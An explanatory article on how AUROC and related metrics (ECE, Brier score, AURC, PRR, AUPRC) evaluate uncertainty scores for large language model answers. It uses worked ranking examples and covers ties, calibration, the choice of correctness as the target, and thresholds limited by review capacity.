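# Evaluating uncertainty scores with AUROC and its partial and deep variants

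## What does the AUROC of an uncertainty score measure?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes answer questions incorrectly, and their wrong answers often read as fluently as their correct ones. An uncertainty score is a number attached to an answer that is meant to be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. With a good score, people can withhold doubtful answers, pass them to a person for checking, or have the model try again.

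The usual measure of such a score's quality is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer. The AUROC is 1 if every wrong answer has a higher score than every correct one, and about 0.5 if the score is unrelated to correctness.

### The test, step by step

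To compute AUROC, researchers have the model answer a set of questions with known answers and give each response a correctness label, "correct" or "wrong". On a multiple-choice exam, this only takes a comparison with the answer key. Free text is harder to label. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, count an answer as correct when its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, exceeds 0.3. Other researchers ask a second language model or human annotators to judge. Any of these methods can mislabel an answer, but AUROC is calculated as if every label were right.

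The method under test gives each answer an uncertainty score without access to the label. The evaluator picks a threshold, flags every answer whose score reaches it, and compares the flags with the labels. Flagging represents whatever a user of the model would do with a doubtful answer. The goal is to detect errors, so wrong answers are the "positive" class. A flag on a wrong answer is a hit, and a flag on a correct answer is a false alarm. The evaluator repeats this for every possible threshold, from one that flags nothing to one that flags everything.

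Five kinds of uncertainty score recur in the literature, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys dozens of variants.

Token probability takes the least computation, because the model already assigns a probability to each token as it writes. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) takes the geometric mean of these probabilities over the answer and subtracts it from 1. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a geometric mean of about 0.71, so its uncertainty score is about 0.29.

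Agreement scores require several answers to the same question, drawn with some randomness. The more the samples disagree, the higher the score.

Semantic entropy refines agreement by comparing meanings, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a post by OATML, a machine learning group at Oxford, describes how to sample about five answers, group those that share a meaning, add up the probabilities within each group, and compute the entropy, which grows as the probability spreads over more groups. A discrete variant can use the number of samples in each group instead of token probabilities. If three samples mean one thing and two mean another, the discrete semantic entropy is $-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.67$. If all five agree, it is 0.

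Stated confidence is simply what the model replies when someone asks how sure it is. A stated 90% becomes an uncertainty score of 0.1.

Trained probes are small classifiers that use the model's internal activations to predict whether a new answer is wrong. Researchers fit them on answers already labeled correct or incorrect.

Agreement and semantic entropy describe a whole set of sampled answers, and Zhu and colleagues point out that they do not establish whether any single answer in the set is reliable. The AUROC of such a score therefore measures how well the spread of answers to a question predicts whether the one labeled answer is correct.

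### From flags to the ROC curve

Four quantities describe what happens at a given threshold, or before anyone has chosen one.

- The error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong. It belongs to the model and the questions, and no threshold changes it.
- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of wrong answers that get a flag.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of correct answers that get a flag by mistake.
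- Specificity is the share of correct answers that escape a flag, which is 1 minus FPR.

TPR is computed only from the wrong answers and FPR only from the correct ones. Several properties of AUROC follow from this.

Each threshold produces one pair of TPR and FPR, called its operating point. The ROC curve plots the operating points of all thresholds, from strictest to loosest, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. It always starts at the bottom left, where the threshold flags no answers, and ends at the top right, where it flags every answer.

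A small example will serve for the rest of the discussion. A model has answered ten questions, five wrongly (W) and five correctly (C), so the error rate is 50%. Two methods score the same ten answers. From most to least uncertain, they produce these orders:

- Method A: W W W C C C C W W C
- Method B: C W W W W W C C C C

Lowering the threshold one answer at a time gives the following operating points.

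| Answers flagged | A: FPR | A: TPR | B: FPR | B: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each wrong answer moves the curve up by 0.2, and each correct answer moves it right by 0.2. Method A's curve rises along the left edge to a TPR of 0.6, runs flat to an FPR of 0.8, rises to a TPR of 1, and then runs flat to an FPR of 1. Method B's curve runs along the bottom to an FPR of 0.2, rises to a TPR of 1, and then follows the top edge to an FPR of 1.

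The curves cross. With no false alarms, method A catches three of the five errors, while method B catches none. At four flags, both methods are at the same operating point. B does better after that, catching all five errors within six flags, while A needs nine.

### Counting pairs

The region under A's curve consists of a rectangle of width 0.8 and height 0.6 and another of width 0.2 and height 1, so A's AUROC is 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68. The region under B's curve is a single rectangle of width 0.8 and height 1, so B's AUROC is 0.80. By this measure, B is the better method.

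Counting pairs of answers gives the same AUROC values without a curve. Five wrong and five correct answers make 25 pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. In method A's order, each of the first three wrong answers ranks above all five correct ones, which gives 15 pairs in the right order. The other two wrong answers each rank above only the last correct one, which adds 2, so the AUROC is 17/25 = 0.68. In method B's order, each wrong answer ranks above four correct ones, so the AUROC is 20/25 = 0.80.

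The two calculations must agree because the ROC plot can be divided into 25 equal cells, one for each pair, with a column for each correct answer and a row for each wrong one. A cell lies under the curve exactly when its wrong answer is flagged before its correct answer, which means the pair is in the right order. The area under the curve is therefore the share of pairs in the right order.

In general, for $n_W$ wrong answers with scores $u_i$ and $n_C$ correct answers with scores $u_j$,

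$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_W\, n_C}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{correct}} \Big(\mathbf{1}[u_i > u_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[u_i = u_j]\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A pair in the right order earns 1, a pair in the wrong order earns 0, and a tie earns a half. The rule is the one that Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, took from the Wilcoxon test, a standard statistical comparison of two groups, and applied to radiologists' ratings of scans.

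Zhu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.791 for one of their uncertainty scores on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. This means that if we pair each wrong answer with each correct one, the wrong answer has the higher score in about 79% of pairs. The AUROC doesn't measure what share of answers the score classifies correctly or how many of the model's answers were wrong.

Many papers reverse this setup. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), for instance, treats correct answers as the positive class and ranks them by confidence. If confidence is just uncertainty with the order reversed, the AUROC is identical, because "the correct answer has more confidence" and "the wrong answer has more uncertainty" describe the same pairs. But that paper's TPR is what we call specificity here, and its FPR is 1 minus our TPR, so its curve is ours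 reflected across the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Anyone comparing one part of the curve across two papers therefore has to check which convention each paper uses.

### Ties and coarse scores

The half credit for ties hardly matters for token probabilities, because two answers rarely get exactly the same value. It matters more for scores built from a handful of samples. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that an agreement score is coarse and that its precision depends on the number of samples.

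The number of distinct meanings among the samples is a good example of a score that produces many ties. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that two estimates of this number detected incorrect answers better than many more complicated methods. With five samples per question, however, the raw count has only five possible values. Discrete semantic entropy has seven, one for each possible combination of group sizes, because it separates a 4–1 split from a 3–2 split, which both count as two meanings. In a test with a thousand answers, a large share of the wrong–correct pairs will therefore be tied.

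Answers with equal scores are flagged together, so the ROC curve jumps from one operating point to the next. A straight sloping line joins the two points, as *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics* describes for models that predict where species live. This line halves the total area of the tied pairs' cells, which is why tied pairs get half credit.

Making a score coarser can raise or lower its AUROC. Suppose a coarser version of method A has only three values, giving the order (W W W C) (C C C) (W W C), with ties inside the brackets. Each of the three early wrong answers ranks above four correct answers and ties with one, for 4.5 points. Each of the two late ones ties with one correct answer and ranks below the rest, for half a point. The total is 14.5 of 25, so AUROC drops from 0.68 to 0.58. Now suppose a coarser version of method B has two values, giving the order (C W W W W W) (C C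 C C). Every wrong answer earns 4.5 points, and AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.90, because the correct answer that B had ranked first is now tied with all five wrong answers.

Coarse scales are better known for lowering the AUROC. Hanley and McNeil analyzed 109 brain scans that a reader had rated on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Pair counting gave 0.893, against 0.911 for a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings, and they attributed the difference to the coarse scale. Straight lines between a few points cut off some of the area under a curve that bulges smoothly toward the top left, whereas a line across a dent like the one in B's curve adds area.

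With only two values the formula becomes very simple. The curve has a single corner between its two ends, and

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}),$$

which is also the average of TPR and specificity at that corner. This is no far-fetched case. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), fine-tuning left a small model stating either 5% or 95% confidence and nothing else. An AUROC for such a score describes one usable operating point, although its name suggests a sweep over many.

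*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found something close to this across a group of small models. When asked for a numerical confidence, the models nearly always stated the maximum. Their AUROCs still ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, which the paper attributes to the 3 to 13% of responses below the maximum. The formula above shows how so few answers can raise AUROC above 0.5. If a model drops below full confidence on 20% of its wrong answers and 4% of its correct ones, its AUROC is 0.58. At an error rate of 30%, only about 9% of its answers would be below full confidence. Beyond the corner at those two rates, the ROC curve is a straight line to the top right, and reaching a point on it requires flagging some of the tied answers at random.

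Zhu and colleagues and Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, give formulas that count only strict wins, whereas Ganguly and colleagues include the half credit for ties. The difference is large for coarse scores. Counting only strict wins, the blunt version of method A would score 0.48 instead of 0.58, and a score that is the same for every answer would get 0 instead of 0.5. The omission is probably mostly one of notation, since standard routines handle ties. Taparia and colleagues built one of their scores from the disagreement among five lightly fine-tuned copies of a model, which would be expected to produce many ties, and three of its four AUROCs lie between 0.498 and 0.500. A strict count would have put such values well below 0.5.

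### An average over the whole curve

AUROC has a third reading, as an average. The area under a curve, divided by the width of the interval it covers, is the curve's average height. The height of the ROC curve is TPR, and FPR runs from 0 to 1, an interval of width 1. So the area is the average TPR over all false-positive rates:

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR}\; d(\text{FPR}).$$

For method A, TPR is 0.6 over four fifths of the range and 1 over the last fifth, and the average is 0.68.

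The same region can be measured sideways. At any given height on the plot, the horizontal distance from the curve to the right-hand edge is 1 minus FPR, which is specificity. Averaging that distance over all heights, with TPR going from 0 to 1, must give the same area:

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 (1-\text{FPR})\; d(\text{TPR}).$$

Method A's specificity is 1 for the first three errors and 0.2 for the last two, so its average specificity is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.68, the same as its average TPR. Method B's average TPR is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.80, and its specificity is 0.8 for every error, so its average specificity is also 0.80.

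The two averages agree because both axes have length 1 and the region is the same. They generally differ when restricted to a band, which is a chosen part of either axis. The averaging is also uniform, so the part of the curve where FPR lies between 0.85 and 0.90 counts as much as a part of the same width near zero, even if no one would set a threshold there.

### What leaves AUROC unchanged

Pair counting uses only the order of the scores, so any rescaling that keeps that order, such as taking logarithms, doubling the scores or mapping them to the interval from 0 to 1, leaves AUROC unchanged. *A Review and Tutorial of Machine Learning Methods*, written for microbiome research, describes this as invariance to monotone transformations. More precisely, the transformation must be strictly increasing, because rounding creates ties and a decreasing function reverses the order, and it must be the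 same for every answer.

Some uncertainty scores with different names always have the same AUROC because they rank answers identically. Liu and colleagues list perplexity and average log probability as separate scores, but perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log probability per token. For the same answers, the two produce the same ranking once the log probability is negated so that higher values of both mean more uncertainty. Ganguly and colleagues subtract the geometric mean probability from 1, which also gives this ranking.

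AUROC does not measure calibration, which is whether answers given 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) therefore classifies AUROC as a measure of ranking, separate from calibration. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), one model's answer probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.811 even though the model was markedly overconfident.

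AUROC also does not depend directly on the error rate, a property that Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, counts among its advantages. Suppose each correct answer in the example appeared ten times with the same score. There would be 5 wrong answers and 50 correct ones, and the error rate would fall from 50% to about 9%. TPR would stay the same at every threshold because the wrong answers would not change. FPR would also stay the same because the number of flagged correct answers and the total number of correct answers would both grow tenfold. Method A would still have an AUROC of 0.68 and method B 0.80.

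A user would still notice the change. At the threshold where method A flags three wrong answers and one correct one, 75% of the flagged answers are wrong. After the multiplication, the same threshold flags three wrong answers and ten correct ones, so 23% of the flagged answers are wrong.

The error rate can still affect AUROC indirectly. Harder questions produce more errors, and usually different ones, which may be easier or harder to tell from correct answers. Using the same 4-billion-parameter model, arrangement of agents and token-probability signal, Ganguly and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.799 for their estimator on school mathematics and 0.690 on medical exam questions. Both the questions and the error rate differ between these tests, and AUROC alone cannot separate their effects.

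AUROC is undefined if a model's answers are all correct or all wrong, because there are no pairs of correct and wrong answers to compare. With only a few errors, it is based on very little data. The rheumatology paper therefore reports no AUROC when a model has fewer than five wrong or fewer than five correct answers. On one of its exams, this excluded GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which made too few mistakes.

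### Values below 0.5

An AUROC below 0.5 means that correct answers get higher uncertainty scores than wrong ones more often than the reverse. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) calls such a measure inverted. Withholding the answers with the highest scores would then work worse than withholding answers at random.

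AUROC can fall below 0.5, the value expected by chance, in practice. Taparia and colleagues measured how much the answers of Google's Gemma 3 27B varied when they reworded the question. The AUROC was 0.761 on trivia questions but 0.334 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so a wrong answer on GSM8K scored higher than a right one in only about a third of pairs. They call the signals on GSM8K weak and suggest that the model reasons its way confidently to wrong results. But 0.334 is far enough below 0.5 that the signal looks more reversed than weak. Errors in labeling answers as right or wrong could produce the same pattern.

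Reversing the sign of a score turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$, so 0.334 would become 0.666. Researchers disagree about whether this makes a method with an AUROC below 0.5 useful. *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* accepts the larger of the two values as a predictor's performance, while the microbiome tutorial concludes that a procedure with a value below 0.5 is worthless. Taking the larger value is reasonable for a gene whose activity might go up or down in a disease. But an uncertainty score has its direction fixed in advance, and a user without labels cannot know that it needs reversing. The right direction can also differ between models. Ganguly and colleagues compared their work with an earlier method that uses token probabilities. On GSM8K, with agents working in sequence, that method had an AUROC of 0.382 with a model of 0.6 billion parameters and 0.756 with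 one of 4 billion. Reversing the score because of the smaller model's result would have lowered the larger model's AUROC to 0.244.

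## Why did AUROC become the usual test of uncertainty scores?

Researchers used AUROC to test uncertainty scores before chatbots existed, on neural networks that sort images and text into categories. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, asked whether the probability that such a network assigns to its chosen category could show which choices were wrong. The probabilities were misleading if taken literally. A network that read handwritten digits assigned an average probability of 86% to its wrong answers, and about 91% to the digits it chose when shown random noise. But wrong answers still tended to have lower probabilities than correct ones, so the order of the probabilities helped to show which answers were wrong.

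AUROC suited this finding because it uses only the order of the scores. It was 97% for the digits, 93% for CIFAR-10 (pictures in ten categories) and 87% for CIFAR-100 (pictures in a hundred categories). The paper also covered film reviews, news stories and speech, and proposed its tasks and measures as a standard for later work. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with showing how to evaluate detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) still cites it as the source for AUROC.

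Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) also used AUROC when they introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They did so "following prior work" and cited a benchmark on diagnosing diabetic eye disease. Their definition of AUROC gives the correct answer the higher uncertainty, but this is surely a slip. On trivia questions, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.79 for a simple count of distinct meanings. The gap was wider on the conversational questions of CoQA, at 0.77 against 0.66.

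A year later, Farquhar and his colleagues at OATML published a larger study in *Nature*, in which they already described AUROC as "widely used". Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning, 0.687 for a trained probe, and 0.698 for P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true.

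Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, examined 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation from the main computational linguistics venues. AUROC appears in 40 of them, about 60%. The next most common measure, which assesses calibration, appears in 26. AUROC became dominant only recently. In their list, two of the seven papers from 2020 to 2022 used it, as did 11 of 24 from 2023 and 2024 and 27 of 36 from 2025 and 2026. The selection probably favors standard measures somewhat, because Ilia and Aziz left out papers with very unusual evaluations.

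*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* covers 159 papers, of which 146 test scores against correctness. Of those 146, 81 report only ranking measures, a family that includes AUROC. But the LM-Polygraph benchmark uses a different ranking measure, the prediction rejection ratio, and *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) treats AUROC as secondary to calibration.

### Do the reasons hold up?

Uncertainty scores come on different scales. Discrete semantic entropy from ten samples runs from 0 to about 2.3, a stated confidence becomes a number between 0 and 1, and a negative log probability has no upper limit. AUROC can compare all three without conversion. Measures that need probabilities require the scores to be converted first, and the conversions researchers use are somewhat arbitrary. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026), for example, rescales each score so that the most uncertain answer in the test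 gets a confidence of 0 and the least uncertain gets 1, whatever the error rate. With this method, a single extreme score shifts the confidence of every other answer.

So this is a good reason, although two methods with similar AUROCs don't necessarily find the same errors. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the 10% of answers that each of several methods ranked most uncertain on QASC, a question-answering benchmark. Of all the answers on the semantic entropy or P(True) lists, only 8% were on both. Each list therefore shared about 15% of its answers with the other, compared with 10% for two unrelated scores.

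AUROC also appeals to researchers because they don't have to choose a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that accuracy is a poor measure when errors are rare, because a detector that never flags anything still has high accuracy. A better measure at a single threshold would depend on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm, which the developers of a general method usually don't know. They can calculate AUROC without knowing this, because it averages over all thresholds. But a user must still pick a threshold eventually, and the average includes thresholds that nobody would use.

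The AUROC of a random score is also always about 0.5, whatever the error rate. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) checked this on 42,475 recommendations by a language model. A random score stayed near 0.5, and a score built from the true labels reached the upper limit. In another of its settings, several real methods fell below 0.5, so a method can do worse than chance.

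AUROC has the same chance level on every set of questions, but 0.80 on one set is not necessarily equivalent to 0.80 on another. Its fixed endpoints still encourage people to grade methods on a single scale. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest in a footnote that 90% to 100% is excellent and 50% to 60% is a fail, though they call this reading "debatable, imprecise".

### Calibration and the Brier score

A confidence score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $c$, a share $c$ of the answers with that confidence is correct. The usual measure of departures from this is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, such as 0 to 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.10, and compares the share of correct answers in each bin with the average confidence there:

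$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Lower values are better. Researchers choose the number of bins. *Probability is Not Enough* uses 20, and *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) uses 15.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2,$$

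where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that answer $i$ is wrong and $y_i$ is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is correct. Lower is again better. The Brier score rewards calibration, but it also rewards probabilities that separate wrong answers from correct ones.

*Probability is Not Enough* gives a small example of how far calibration and AUROC can diverge. A model answers three questions, the first two correctly, with confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The order is perfect, so AUROC is 1. The paper then replaces the confidences with tiny numbers in the same order, and AUROC stays at 1. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* mentions the opposite case, a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy. The formulas above, with 20 bins, give these results:

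| Confidence in the three answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| $9\times10^{-3}$, $8\times10^{-10}$, $7.99\times10^{-10}$ | 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |

The constant scores best on ECE, even though it can't help anyone decide which answer to check. AUROC does not distinguish the sensible confidences from the absurd ones. The first row is clearly ahead only on the Brier score.

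The Brier score and ECE both depend on the error rate. *Decision Readouts for Text-Mediated Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that a forecaster who always predicts the base rate $\pi$ has a Brier score of $\pi(1-\pi)$. That is 0.21 at an error rate of 30% and about 0.05 at 5%, so a low Brier score may only mean that the model is rarely wrong. *Probability is Not Enough* discards answers at random until its tests contain as many correct answers as wrong ones. Apart from sampling noise, this doesn't change AUROC, but it would raise ECE from 0 to 0.3 for a model that is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time.

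Calibration is often easier to fix than ranking. *One Model, Two Precisions* fits a logistic curve on half of its questions to turn raw confidence into better probabilities before it computes ECE. As long as the curve rises, it keeps the scores in the same order, so it leaves AUROC unchanged and can't fix a bad ranking. This is a fair reason to test ranking first. But a good ranking doesn't help a user interpret "90% confident" on a screen unless someone has calibrated the scores on similar questions.

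Kuhn and colleagues also objected that computing the Brier score for free text would require adding up the probability of every possible wording of the correct answer, which is intractable. That is true if the probability must come from the model's distribution over texts. But a Brier score only needs a probability that the one labeled answer is wrong, and a stated confidence or a recalibrated entropy can provide that. Ten of the 67 papers in Ilia and Aziz's list report Brier scores.

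### Measures of abstention and precision

Several rivals of AUROC describe what happens when a system withholds its most uncertain answers.

The risk-coverage curve starts from the most certain answer and adds the others one at a time. Coverage is the share of answers kept so far, and risk is the error rate among them. AURC, the area under this curve, is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better. A random score has an expected AURC equal to the model's error rate.

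Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above 0 if the model makes mistakes, because the curve must end at the full error rate. Excess AURC (E-AURC) subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking.

The accuracy-rejection curve plots the accuracy of the kept answers against the share rejected. The area under it (AURAC, sometimes AUARC) contains the same information as AURC, and equals 1 minus AURC if both measures average over the same steps. OATML reported AURAC alongside AUROC in the *Nature* study to show the gain in accuracy that users would notice.

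The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) rescales the result so that a random score gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. In the version based on the accuracy of the kept answers, it is

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}.$$

The precision-recall curve describes the flagged answers instead of the kept ones. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the same as TPR. Better scores have a higher area under this curve (AUPRC), and a random score has an AUPRC of roughly the error rate. A common way to compute AUPRC is average precision, which averages the precision measured each time the loosening threshold flags another wrong answer.

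Methods A and B from the earlier example show how the measures behave. A ranked the ten answers, from most to least uncertain, as W W W C C C C W W C, and B ranked them as C W W W W W C C C C. The right-hand columns show the same rankings with each correct answer repeated ten times, which lowers the error rate from 50% to 9%.

| Measure | A, 50% wrong | B, 50% wrong | A, 9% wrong | B, 9% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
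| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.401 | 0.252 | 0.061 | 0.024 |
| E-AURC (lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.075 | 0.056 | 0.019 |
| AURAC | 0.599 | 0.748 | 0.939 | 0.976 |
| PRR | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| AUPRC (average precision) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.22 |

If only the proportion of wrong answers changes, AUROC stays the same, but risk and precision change. AUROC uses TPR and FPR, which are calculated separately over the wrong and the correct answers. Risk divides by all the kept answers and precision by all the flagged ones, so both depend on the mix of wrong and correct answers.

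The effect can be large enough to mislead. Method A has a much lower AURC on the easier set than method B has on the harder set, although B has the lower AURC when both are tested on the same set. Subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking doesn't fix this, since A's E-AURC also falls by three quarters. PRR comes closest to removing the dependence, but it still changes slightly.

Average precision even reverses the order of the two methods. A's three most uncertain answers are all wrong, so its precision starts at 100%, whereas B's most uncertain answer is correct. AURC depends heavily on the other end of the ranking, where A does badly because two of its three most certain answers are wrong.

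Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUPRC alongside AUROC because they considered AUROC less than ideal when one class is much rarer than the other. Their image results show that AUPRC is hard to compare across tests. With errors as the positive class, it was 48% for the digits, 43% for CIFAR-10 and 62% for CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 had the highest AUPRC but the lowest AUROC. However, its chance level for AUPRC was also much higher, at 21% against 1.7% for the digits, because the network made far more mistakes on it. AUPRC also depends on which class is treated as positive. With correct answers as the positive class, it rises to 100% for the digits, while AUROC stays the same. OATML's description of AUROC as accounting for "both precision and recall" is therefore loose, since precision depends on the error rate and AUROC doesn't.

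AURC and AUPRC depend on the model's error rate, which is useful when choosing between two complete systems, because it matters how many errors get through and a more accurate model should score better for making fewer. The dependence is harmless when several uncertainty scores rank the same answers from the same model, because the error rate is then the same for all of them. It is a problem when a paper compares AURC or AUPRC across models or question sets and attributes the difference to the uncertainty score.

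None of these measures, in its usual form, depends on how serious an error is. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) tests language models that mark students' work. It adds the C-index, an extension of AUROC that measures how often, in a pair of answers, the one with the larger grading error also has the higher uncertainty.

### Is correctness the right target?

Using AUROC against correctness labels assumes that a good uncertainty score should be high when the answer is wrong, which some researchers reject. A model can be consistently wrong, in which case a faithful measure of its uncertainty should be low. It can also vary among acceptable answers. If asked to name a French river, it might say the Loire, the Seine and the Rhône in turn, and semantic entropy would be high although every answer is correct. Both cases lower the score's AUROC.

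*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* defines uncertainty as the spread of the model's predictions. This spread has no true value to check a score against, so researchers use stand-ins, and correctness is by far the most popular. Eleven of the surveyed papers test whether an answer is grounded in a supplied text, and three test whether the question is unclear or unanswerable.

OATML designed semantic entropy to detect only confabulations, its term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. In the *Nature* study, however, OATML tested the method against all errors, including misconceptions that the model repeats every time, and described the results as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. This is plausible, because leaving out the consistent errors would remove wrong answers with low entropy and so raise AUROC.

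Chen and colleagues, in their position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argue that most current methods are just unsupervised clustering, meaning that they sort answers into groups without information about which group is right. Semantic entropy does this explicitly. Graph-based methods link sampled answers by similarity and use the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links to estimate how many separate groups there are. Both measure how consistent the answers are with each other. In Chen and colleagues' slides, a model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia three times in a row, and the user concludes that the answer must be right.

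Their case is weaker for P(True), which doesn't have to compare samples. As evidence, they plot the model's internal states and find that answers with high and low P(True) fall into separate regions. But the model computes this probability from those states, so we should expect some separation whatever the probability measures. They also exempt token-level entropy, ensembles of separately trained models, and probes trained on correctness labels.

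A measure of consistency can still predict errors if models give less consistent answers when they are wrong, and semantic entropy's average AUROC of 0.790 suggests that they often do. Chen and colleagues argue, however, that such averages mostly reflect easy cases and hide the confident errors that matter most.

They still defend correctness as the target. One objection is that uncertainty describes belief, not truth, so a good measure should report high confidence when a model firmly believes something false, and the fault lies in the model rather than the measure. They reply that people who rely on a model need to know which of its answers are wrong, and a score that faithfully reports confidence in a false answer does not protect them. They grant that measuring belief is useful for research, but add that a field which scores its methods by AUROC against correctness has already accepted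 truth as the standard.

For anyone deciding whether to act on an answer, this reply seems right. The Sydney answer needs a flag however confident the model is, and a flag on the Loire answer is a false alarm. But this makes it hard to judge a method by its AUROC. A low value can mean that the method measures the model's uncertainty badly, or that it measures it well and the model is confident in wrong answers.

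The reply also applies only when answers are right or wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that even free-form medical or legal text contains claims that are true or false, such as whether a dose is safe or a cited case exists, and they want evaluators to check these claims one by one. They accept that creative writing may have no labels to test against, in which case AUROC cannot be computed.

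## When do unrealistic thresholds make AUROC misleading?

AUROC gives every false-positive rate the same weight, including rates above 0.5, where the threshold flags most of the correct answers and a user might as well check everything. TPR never falls as the threshold loosens, so these rates contribute at least half of the total area.

Carrington, Manuel and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep ROC Analysis and AUC as Balanced Average Accuracy* that critics object to these unused operating points. Carrington and his colleagues also object to measures at a single threshold, because performance can change rapidly at nearby thresholds.

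Method A ranks the ten answers in the running example as W W W C C C C W W C. Suppose a new version moves the last two errors up two places each, giving W W W C C W W C C C. AUROC rises from 0.68 to 0.84, above method B's 0.80. But the first five answers are the same as before, so a user who checks no more than half of the answers catches no additional errors.

### How many answers can someone check?

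Suppose a company's model gives 1,000 answers a day, 50 of them wrong, and methods A and B keep their original ROC curves. Each W now stands for 10 wrong answers and each C for 190 correct ones. Method A ranks 30 wrong answers first, then 760 correct, the other 20 wrong and the last 190 correct. Method B ranks 190 correct answers first, then all 50 wrong and the other 760 correct.

| Answers reviewed | Errors A catches | Errors B catches |
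|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 190 | 30 | 0 |
| 220 | 30 | 30 |
| 240 | 30 | 50 |
| 810 | 50 | 50 |

B has the higher AUROC, but a company that can review fewer than 220 answers a day catches more errors with A, and B is useless if it can review only 30.

Review capacity limits how much of the ROC curve is usable. At an error rate of $\pi$, a threshold flags a share $\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$ of all answers. If only 30 answers can be reviewed and 950 answers are correct, FPR cannot exceed 30/950, or about 3.2%. AUROC still includes the other 97% of the horizontal axis.

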